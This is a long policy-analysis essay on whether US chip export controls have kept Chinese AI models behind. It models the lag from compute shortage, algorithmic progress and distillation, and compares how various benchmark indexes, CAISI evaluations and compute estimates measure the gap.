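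There is considerable evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, said that those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Anthropic later counted seven Chinese labs and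 said that the largest campaign came from operators it linked to Alibaba, according to the broadcaster WDEZ.

Accusations about particular models are harder to assess. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers said there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, saying that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*).

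Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges measures how much the companies took and is weak evidence of how much it helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. However, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated in July that the American lead was six to nine months and could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, according to Seth. Chhabra gave no calculation.

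### From a shortage of chips to a lag in months

A simple formula shows how these advantages combine. Suppose the leader has r times as much compute as the follower. Each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g, and each side's supply grows by a factor of k. A year after the leader reaches some level, the follower needs g times less compute to match it and has k times more. The follower therefore closes a distance of g × k every year, and the lag in years is

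lag = ln(r) / ln(g × k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g × k were 10, a hundredfold shortage would mean a lag of two years. If distillation cuts the follower's needs by a factor of d, then r / d takes the place of r.

Estimates of g have risen. Older ones were around 3 or 4, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. But these estimates mostly leave out improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate tries to include them. In it, Ho's best guess is 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

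Others have compared models released at different times to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median reduction of about 10× per year this way, but calls the method unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, found reductions of between 16× and 60× per year with a similar method and expects about 20× for the following year.

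The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and a dollar buys more computation each year. k = 5 is therefore reasonable for the leaders, though China's growth could be slower. The table gives the lag for g = 3 and k = 4, which are typical of older estimates, and for the newer values, g = 10 and k = 5.

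| Follower's position | Lag with g = 3, k = 4 | Lag with g = 10, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A tenth of the leader's compute, no distillation** | 11.1 months | 7.1 months |
| **A tenth of the compute, and distillation cuts the need threefold** | 5.8 months | 3.7 months |
| **A third of the compute, no distillation** | 5.3 months | 3.4 months |

A country that has a tenth of the leader's compute and distills the leader's models lags by almost the same amount as a country that has a third of the compute and doesn't distill. The two lags differ by half a month or less, which is too little for anyone to measure. Strict controls could produce the larger compute shortage and leaky controls the smaller one, so a short lag is consistent with either.

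Concentrating resources can have the same effect. In the formula, r is the compute shortage in the project that produces the flagship model, which Heim argues can be much smaller than the national shortage. If China has a tenth of America's compute but devotes three times as large a share to its best model, r is about 3.3, and the lag is again under four months on the newer values.

The 7.1 months in the table matches the average lag of Chinese models, which is seven months, but the match could easily be luck. If k is 5 and g is anywhere in Ho's range of 2 to 50, a tenfold shortage could mean a lag of anything from 5 to 12 months. Conversely, a seven-month lag could come from a shortage of anywhere from about fourfold to twenty-five-fold, or up to seventy-five-fold if distillation also saves a factor of three. We can therefore infer very little from the average lag about how short of chips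 China is.

Chhabra estimates that distillation shortened the lag by six to nine months. On the newer values of g, distillation would have to have cut the compute Chinese labs needed by a factor of 7 to 19, but Ho doubts that it can reduce compute by a factor of ten. On the older values, the factor is only 3.5 to 6.5, which is close to Ho's guess. Some double counting is also likely, because the newer values of g include gains from better training data, and some of that data comes from distillation.

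Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the shortage, even a large cut in compute adds little to the lag. Halving the follower's compute adds about two months on the newer values and a little over three on the older ones. Supporters and critics of the controls might disagree about whether two months is valuable, but neither could easily detect it in a lag that has varied between four and 14 months. The lag also shrinks when progress speeds up. With the shortage fixed at tenfold, moving from the older values to the newer ones cuts the lag from 11 months to seven. So part of the narrowing that critics attribute to failing controls could have happened without any increase in China's chip supply relative to that of the United States.

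The formula assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides, which strict controls would presumably prevent. Suppose g is 10 and China starts with a tenth of America's compute, but its supply grows threefold a year while America's grows fivefold. China would then need about eight months to match today's best American model. Two years later, America would have almost 28 times as much compute as China, and China would need nearly a year to match the best American model of that date. Controls that slow the growth of China's supply should therefore lengthen the lag over time.

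Leaders may also benefit more from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one. According to Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. If other improvements behave the same way, a developer with less compute gains less from each, and the lag is longer than the formula implies.

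### What else has to be true

The formula explains how a follower can stay close, but it helps defend the controls only if benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that have become cheap. If benchmarks included many expensive tasks and Chinese models still matched American ones, the claim that followers trail on expensive tasks would be wrong. A test on which Chinese models do badly offers a way to check this. Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on general benchmarks but fell far behind when British and American government testers asked it to exploit software flaws.

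Followers might also trail on tasks where they can't learn from the leader's answers, however little compute those tasks take. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few hacking answers to train on. If that explains Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, the model would be weak at it even if hacking took little compute to learn. If the problem is compute, restricting chips should preserve the American lead, but if it is access to answers, closing fraudulent accounts may do more.

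A second assumption is that the leaders use their extra compute to develop capabilities that others can't soon copy. They might instead use much of it to serve customers, or to make improvements too small to matter. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its models' percentage scores did not rise in proportion, and could not have, because they are capped at 100%. In the scenario that Gundlach and colleagues describe, spending like this eventually buys almost no advantage, and a follower short of chips catches up on nearly everything.

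This assumption has better support in the history of AI research. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws and the reasoning model, and that labs spend most of their compute on experiments. American labs may also gain by using their best systems to speed up their own research. Ho thinks this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

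Finally, the shortage has to come from the controls, but the formula gives the same result whatever the reason r is 10. Ho attributes the shortage to both the export controls and China's weaker domestic chip production, which the controls on chipmaking machines are meant to limit.

### Whether any result could count against it

An obvious objection to the claim that Chinese models match American ones only on cheap tasks is that its defenders can make it impossible to disprove. Whenever a Chinese model matches an American one on some test, they can reply that the task had become cheap and point to a harder one, and they can do the same again if a Chinese model passes the harder test. If "cheap" comes to mean only "something a Chinese model can do", the claim is true by definition.

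The choice of measure makes such retreats easy. Fogelson and colleagues observe that the gap between the United States and China might grow on one measure and shrink on a very similar one, so anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that suits their argument. The lag formula has the same problem if its user can pick g and d afterwards. A version of this complaint applies to Heim, who predicted parity in 2025 but also said that the controls might hurt more later, so narrow and wide gaps both fit his account. To his credit, he made a dated forecast that could fail, and it did fail on Epoch's index. But the forecast was about how good Chinese models would be, and he did not say what result would persuade him that the controls weren't working.

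Defenders could answer the complaint by defining "expensive" in advance, in a way that does not depend on whether a Chinese model has done the task. One possible measure is the compute that the first successful model used, reduced each year by an agreed value of g. They could then publish a list of tasks that meet the definition before anyone tests Chinese models on them. If a Chinese model passed several of these first, or within a few weeks of the first American model, the reading would be in doubt. Agreeing on the list would take some work, because American companies rarely disclose how much compute they use.

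Defenders could also commit to a date. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. With a tenfold shortage and the newer values of g and k, a Chinese model should reach that score around April 2027. Ho's range for g gives dates from February to September. If distillation saves a factor of three, the central estimate moves to January, so defenders would have to say beforehand how much they think it saves. A correct forecast would support this account of how followers catch up, but it would not show that the controls had caused the shortage. To show that, defenders would also need to forecast how much the lag should grow if Chinese labs lost a known share of their compute.

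Some forecasts come close to this. In April 2026, Epoch AI's Ho thought it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese AI would narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. This forecast could turn out wrong, but people could argue about what "much" means.

A reader made a more exact forecast in a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations had scored 65.9 on an index of ten benchmarks. The reader predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least compute used to train a model that scored 65 would be about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirteenth as many, and gave an 80 percent chance that the figure would fall between 6 × 10²² and 10²⁴. A forecast of the lag between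 American and Chinese models could likewise specify the index, score, date and range before the result is known.

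## How benchmark scores shrink or stretch a capability gap

That kind of forecast needs an agreed index, because the measured American lead varies widely between indexes. Few of the estimates published in 2026 measure the same thing.

The 2.7 percent gap that Kumar and Sahu cite comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence found a much larger gap that same spring. It had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year but fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

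The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, measures the gap in time. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months in its own paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to perform as well as American models that were two months old.

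Epoch AI's seven-month average covers 2023 to about the end of 2025. It includes the 14 months it took a Chinese model to overtake GPT-4, so it is a better guide to those three years than to the present. Epoch AI's separate figure for January to May 2026 is four months for the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. A Mozilla report also gives four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

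The "up to nine months" in Ahmed's November article is a forecast that appears to come from internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes those discussions based on a report by The Information, a technology news site. DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely. The forecast was therefore about losing access to American models' answers, and the researchers made it before the November rule on renting chips abroad.

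| Source | Period | Gap | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 2.7% | Ratings based on users' votes |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Early 2026 to October | 15%, 9%, 6%, then about 3% | "Performance", which press accounts do not define |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Release dates of models with equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) |
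| CAISI | May 2026 | 8 months | Release dates of models with equal estimated ability |
| DeepSeek researchers, via Parekh | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months, rising to 9 without distillation | The researchers' own judgement |

### What the 2.7 percent measures

Stanford's figure is based on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

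On a chess scale, only the difference d between two ratings has a meaning. It gives the probability that a voter prefers the higher-rated model:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39, P is about 0.56, so voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating or subtract 1,000 without changing how people vote, but the relative gap would be 1.6 percent in the first case and 8.4 percent in the second.

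Votes can understate a capability gap, so a 56 percent preference may also reflect a larger gap than it suggests. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. Few people would have called those two models close, yet the formula implies that voters still preferred Vicuna's answer 27 percent of the time. One likely reason is that many people ask for things both models can do, and on harder questions they may not be able to tell which answer is right.

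Stanford's data can be used to convert the gap roughly into time. The leading American model scored 1,405 points in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap is about five months of American progress, which is close to several of the estimates in months. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 trailed by only 5 points, or less than a month. The American lead on Arena was therefore larger in March 2026 than in February 2025, although it fluctuated in between.

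Arena ratings can also reflect how much a company has prepared its models for Arena. Stanford HAI cites research showing that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from the site, and that companies may be able to test several versions of a model there without a public record. The 39-point difference would understate the capability gap if Chinese companies did more of this than American ones, and overstate it if they did less.

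Bloomberg's percentages are harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews mentions a ranking called LiveBench but does not say that the percentages come from it. If they are differences between scores on a test with a maximum of 100, they could have shrunk partly because both countries' models were approaching that maximum.

### How a ceiling hides a gap

A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. Fogelson and colleagues proved that any gap on a capped scale eventually closes. The important question for 2026 is how much of the narrowing between US and Chinese models' scores is due to saturation.

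The gap between two models' benchmark scores can shrink even when the leader's advantage, measured in odds, stays the same. A model that solves 80 percent of a set of tasks succeeds four times for every failure, so its odds are 4 to 1. Suppose the leader's odds on every task are always three times the follower's. If the follower solves half the tasks, the leader solves 75 percent, a gap of 25 points. If both models' odds then improve tenfold, the leader scores 97 percent and the follower 91 percent, a gap of 6 points. After another tenfold improvement, the gap is less than one point.

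Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses this idea to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of the questions. CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The model's odds are then e^(θ − δ). If we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels out, leaving e^(θ₁ − θ₂). In this theory the ratio is the same on every task, so it can show a difference in ability that percentages hide when scores are near the maximum. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

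The ECI works similarly but treats each benchmark as a unit and also estimates a slope, which describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A benchmark that most models have saturated therefore has little influence on the ranking of the strongest ones. In a plain average of percentages, it would narrow the gaps between their scores.

Saturation alone could have narrowed the gap Bloomberg reported from 15 percent to 3, but scores would have had to rise a lot in nine months. If the leader had twice the follower's odds of a correct answer throughout, a 15-point gap could mean scores of 75 and 60, which would have to reach about 97 and 94 for the gap to shrink to 3 points. Scores on some benchmarks have risen that quickly. But China Daily links the latest fall to one DeepSeek release, so better Chinese models probably account for much of it, at least on whatever Bloomberg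 was measuring.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, test by test

Readers can use CAISI's results to check this on individual benchmarks. In its May evaluation, CAISI put V4 Pro's ability at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4 Pro, at 1,260. A 400-point difference on CAISI's scale corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its report on a newer Chinese model it tested in July. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead therefore means that it had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

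The table gives CAISI's scores in percent. Each ratio divides GPT-5.5's odds by the Chinese model's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Ratio of odds | GLM-5.2 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PUMaC 2024** (competition math) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 1.0 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| **FrontierScience** (science problems) | 79.0 | 73.5 | 1.4 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** (bugs in real software) | 81.0 | 73.6 | 1.5 | 75.3 | 1.4 |
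| **GPQA Diamond** (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 90.4 | 2.3 | 91.4 | 2.0 |
| **SMT 2025** (competition math) | 98.7 | 95.7 | 3.4 | 97.8 | 1.7 |
| **OTIS-AIME 2025** (competition math) | 100 | 97.1 | Undefined | 98.6 | Undefined |
| **ARC-AGI-2** (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | 4.4 | No result | No result |
| **PortBench** (rewriting programs in another language) | 78.0 | 43.8 | 4.5 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
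| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (hacking challenges) | 70.5 | 32 | 5.1 | 39.3 | 3.7 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points on the first six benchmarks and 35 on the last three. Two analysts could therefore compare the same models honestly and reach opposite conclusions about convergence, depending on which benchmarks they included.

Some gaps are small because both models score near the maximum. V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on SMT 2025, but GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were more than three times as high. The saturated math tests can even rank models in the wrong order. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on SMT 2025 but 38 points lower on PortBench.

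Mythos Preview scored 89.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, well above GPT-5.5's 81, so there was still room to improve and a ceiling does not explain the results. V4 Pro's ratio of 1.5 suggests that it really was close to GPT-5.5 at fixing this kind of bug. On FrontierScience, the two models' margins of error overlap. Part of the convergence therefore comes from ceilings, and part seems real but is confined to certain kinds of task.

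These ratios are rough, however. Near the maximum score, they depend heavily on a few questions. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96.4 percent on PUMaC 2024, equivalent to 53 of its 55 problems, and one more correct answer would have roughly doubled either model's odds. A perfect score has no finite odds. Rounding the SMT 2025 scores to whole percentages raises the ratio from 3.4 to 4.1. The highest ratio in the table, for the hacking challenges, uses a V4 Pro score that CAISI estimated from a subset of the challenges.

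A benchmark can also shrink a gap by mixing easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks are easy and half are very hard, and the leader's odds of solving each task are ten times the follower's, the follower might solve 91 percent of the easy tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 46 percent overall. The leader would then solve 99 percent and 9 percent, or 54 percent overall. Calculated from those totals, the leader's odds are only 1.4 times the follower's, because most tasks were either too easy or too hard to show the tenfold advantage.

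This is probably why CAISI's estimate of 14, which uses results on individual tasks, is higher than any ratio in the table. V4 Pro's low ratio on SWE-Bench Verified could also partly reflect the mixture of bugs in that test. Confirming that the gap differs between kinds of work would require comparing tasks of similar difficulty.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. This gap isn't directly comparable with V4 Pro's eight months because the tests had changed. The July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and add ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview. Among the benchmarks in both reports, GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro on the hacking challenges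 and no better on PortBench.

The gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. GPT-5.5 was generally available, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations. In its July capability tests, CAISI also ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do. Its results therefore describe what American companies had built, including capabilities that ordinary customers could not use.

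### One model on two indexes

Different indexes can disagree about whether China is catching up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, compared two indexes just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. On the first, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, American models had reached Kimi K3's level about a month and a half earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models showed a gap of just under three months, and China would take the lead in 2027 if those trends continued.

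On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines were six months apart and never crossed.

| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag between trend lines | Projected crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Analysis** | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months | 2027 |
| **ECI** | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months | None |

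The indexes weight results differently. The Artificial Analysis index puts 58 percent of its weight on short programming problems and agent work, in which a model carries out a job over many steps. Its designers set the weights by hand, and a point on an easy test can count as much as a point on a hard one. The ECI gives more credit for results that only a very capable model could achieve, such as a high score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2 on that test.

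The maximum score of 100 on the Artificial Analysis index could also make the leaders appear to slow down. But when scaling01 corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.AI still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American companies. Other possible explanations include distillation, that following is easier than leading, and that companies can see what the index tests and train for it.

scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general capability. This seems a fair division, but it does not make the ECI right for every purpose. A company choosing a model for routine programming has good reason to prefer the Artificial Analysis index, on which China is nearly level. Washington's aim of keeping a lead in the most advanced work is closer to what the ECI measures.

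The ECI estimate was uncertain too. The 90 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3's score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's figures, the low end matches the American models of December 2025 and the high end matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The lag could therefore have been about three to seven months, and the top of that range roughly equals the longer of the two estimates from the Artificial Analysis index.

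Even if everyone accepted the scores, analysts would have to decide when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI gets a four-month gap for open-weight models by treating two models as equal unless the older one is significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the newer model must have a strictly higher estimated score. In its US–China comparison, Epoch AI instead counts scores within one point of each other as equal.

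Under the lag formula, halving China's compute would also change the lag by roughly two months. A technical decision about ties can thus change the measured lag as much as a large cut in chip supply can, so it is risky to attribute differences between lags from different sources to policy.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag on about the day it came out, when a lag is at its shortest. If the American frontier keeps advancing and no better Chinese model appears, a five-month lag becomes an eleven-month lag half a year later. Epoch AI averages the gap across every day, which makes its figures longer. Timing will matter more if Chinese releases become less frequent. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business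 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The figures so far count the months since American models reached the level of today's Chinese models. We can also estimate how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American level. scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice Kimi K3's measured lag, because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier American trend.

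### Tuning to public tests

In CAISI's table, Chinese models are close to US models on some benchmarks and far behind on others. This pattern would make sense if followers match leaders on tasks that need little compute and trail on tasks that need a lot. But developers could produce much the same pattern by preparing for well-known tests. They can train a model on problems that resemble a public benchmark, or try several versions and release the one that scores best. Sometimes the test questions themselves end up in the training data. In each case, the model's score on that benchmark rises more than its general ability, while its scores on unfamiliar tests show how far behind it still is.

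Every developer can tune its models to public benchmarks, and this distorts a comparison between countries only if one side does it more. Epoch AI thinks that may be happening, citing evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, "plausibly because they more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks". Epoch's index relies on public results, so it may understate the gap.

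If Chinese models' results are uneven because some tasks need much more compute, the models have caught up on the tasks that need little, and a shortage of compute is a natural explanation for their lag on the others. If the results are uneven because developers tuned the models to public benchmarks, the models may be behind on ordinary tasks too, and private test results are little help in identifying which tasks need a lot of compute. In either case, a small gap on public benchmarks is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

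Comparing two software benchmarks in CAISI's table cannot separate the effect of tuning to familiar tests from the effect of more demanding tasks. GPT-5.5 had 1.5 times V4 Pro's odds of success on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public and well known, but 4.5 times on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Tuning could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could the tasks themselves. PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, which is probably a longer job than fixing a bug in SWE-Bench Verified, and CAISI allowed models twice as many tokens for it.

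The difference also depends on the choice of American model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, the public test, and 60.7 percent on PortBench, the private one. Its odds of success were 2.4 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 2.0 times on PortBench. V4 Pro therefore did slightly better relative to Opus 4.8 on PortBench, which it could not have been trained on. Perhaps Anthropic's models are especially good at SWE-Bench Verified, or had more exposure to it in training.

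The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that CAISI tested in May, point more clearly toward demanding tasks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-Bench Verified** | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| **FrontierScience** | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| **PortBench** | 78 | 41 | 44 |
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** | 71 | 32 | 32 |

OpenAI's small model and V4 Pro fall short of OpenAI's large model on the same tests, and by almost the same amounts. Neither Chinese developers' habits nor export controls can explain the small model's shortfall. The simplest explanation is that less capable models in general can do well on the first two tests but not on the other two. OpenAI might also have tuned its small model to public tests, but both models did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. This supports the idea that followers trail on harder tasks, but it does not show that those tasks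 are harder because they take more compute to learn.

A cleaner test would compare scores on two sets of questions written by the same people at the same difficulty, one already public and one that no developer had seen. If Chinese models' scores dropped more than American models' scores on the unseen set, tuning would be the likely cause. If Chinese models fell further behind only as the tasks became longer or harder, whether or not the questions were public, tuning could not explain the wider gap.

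### Can CAISI's figures be trusted?

CAISI's estimate of a longer lag depends on tests that outsiders cannot fully check, and CAISI is not neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and its evaluations compare American products with their foreign competitors. It is less clear which result would suit it. A wide gap would make both the controls and American models look good, but a narrow one can be used to argue for stricter rules, as Anthropic did in July.

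Results from private tests are hard to verify. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench or check its tasks for flaws, and CAISI has published only a brief description of it. But publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, and PortBench would then be open to the same doubts as SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI's main answer to the charge of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also took steps that helped the Chinese models, such as using their developers' recommended settings and reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result to make sure it was running V4 Pro properly. It used a prompt from Z.AI for GLM-5.2's math tests. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, a drop larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on those tests.

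Evaluators who choose benchmarks in advance must still decide how much each should count. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, which are hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and math. The May table has three math tests but only one for hacking and one for abstract reasoning. The three of the nine benchmarks on which V4 Pro was furthest behind therefore carry half the total weight. An analyst who cared mainly about science and math would give those three much less weight and find a lag shorter than eight months, while one who worried about cyberattacks would find V4 Pro further behind.

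## What the gap would have been without the controls

Even a benchmark that everyone trusted would not be enough to show whether the export controls work, because their effect also depends on how large the gap would be without them. The table uses Epoch AI's average lag of seven months as the actual gap and shows how the estimated effect changes with the gap assumed without controls.

| China's position without the controls | Effect of the controls on the lag |
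|---|---|
| **10 months behind** | −3 months (the controls have helped China) |
| **7 months behind** | None |
| **Level** | 7 months |
| **3 months ahead** | 10 months |

Most published estimates of the actual gap are within a few months of each other, but the counterfactual positions in the table span more than a year, and none is absurd. Without the controls, China might have taken the lead, because it has plenty of engineers and electricity. It might also have trailed by a long way, because its AI companies have much less money than their American rivals.

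### How much compute the controls kept from China

To judge the controls, we need to know how much compute they actually took away. Similarly, if most patients in a drug trial never take the pills, the trial shows that prescribing the drug did little good, but not whether the drug works.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 14 percent of the world's total. The 90 percent range was 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

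| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Position under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A100s and similar chips bought before October 2022** | 63,000 | Legal |
| **A800s and H800s** | 155,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| **H20s and AMD's equivalent** | 245,000 | Legal until April 2025 |
| **Smuggled chips** | 452,000 | Illegal |
| **Chinese companies' own chips** | 904,000 | Legal, but many contained illegally obtained parts |
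| **Chips rented abroad** | 1,026,000 | Largely unrestricted until November 2026 |

About two thirds of this compute comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented after the first rules took effect. Much of the domestic supply also depended on getting around the rules. Huawei's chips account for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and TSMC made many of their dies, the silicon pieces that do the computing, for Huawei's proxy company. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) put the number of TSMC-made dies at hundreds of thousands or more. Chris Miller, in AI Frontiers, put it above two million and called the proxy Huawei's largest supplier. Huawei uses one die in its 910B chip and two in its 910C, so the chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies, nearly all of which TSMC could have made.

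The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much of the smuggling investigators and journalists have found, which Epoch AI thinks could be anything from 10 to 80 percent.

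Rented compute is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower one more likely if press reports are accurate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials were still mapping these rentals in August 2026.

It is also unclear how much rented chips help with training. ChinaTalk thought the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centers probably ruled out large training runs. A reader objected that distance should not be a barrier, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader seems to be right about distance, because the chips that have to exchange data constantly during training are all in the same place. Moonshot also warned that it would release major models less often without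 overseas compute, which suggests that rented chips help with development.

Washington hardly tried to restrict rentals until November 2026, so their contribution to Chinese AI is little evidence of whether restricting them would work. It did try to stop direct sales, but smuggling offset part of the effect. While the A800 and H800 were legal, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to CSIS. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times count that Epoch AI cites. Each tightening therefore removed less compute than the banned chips had supplied.

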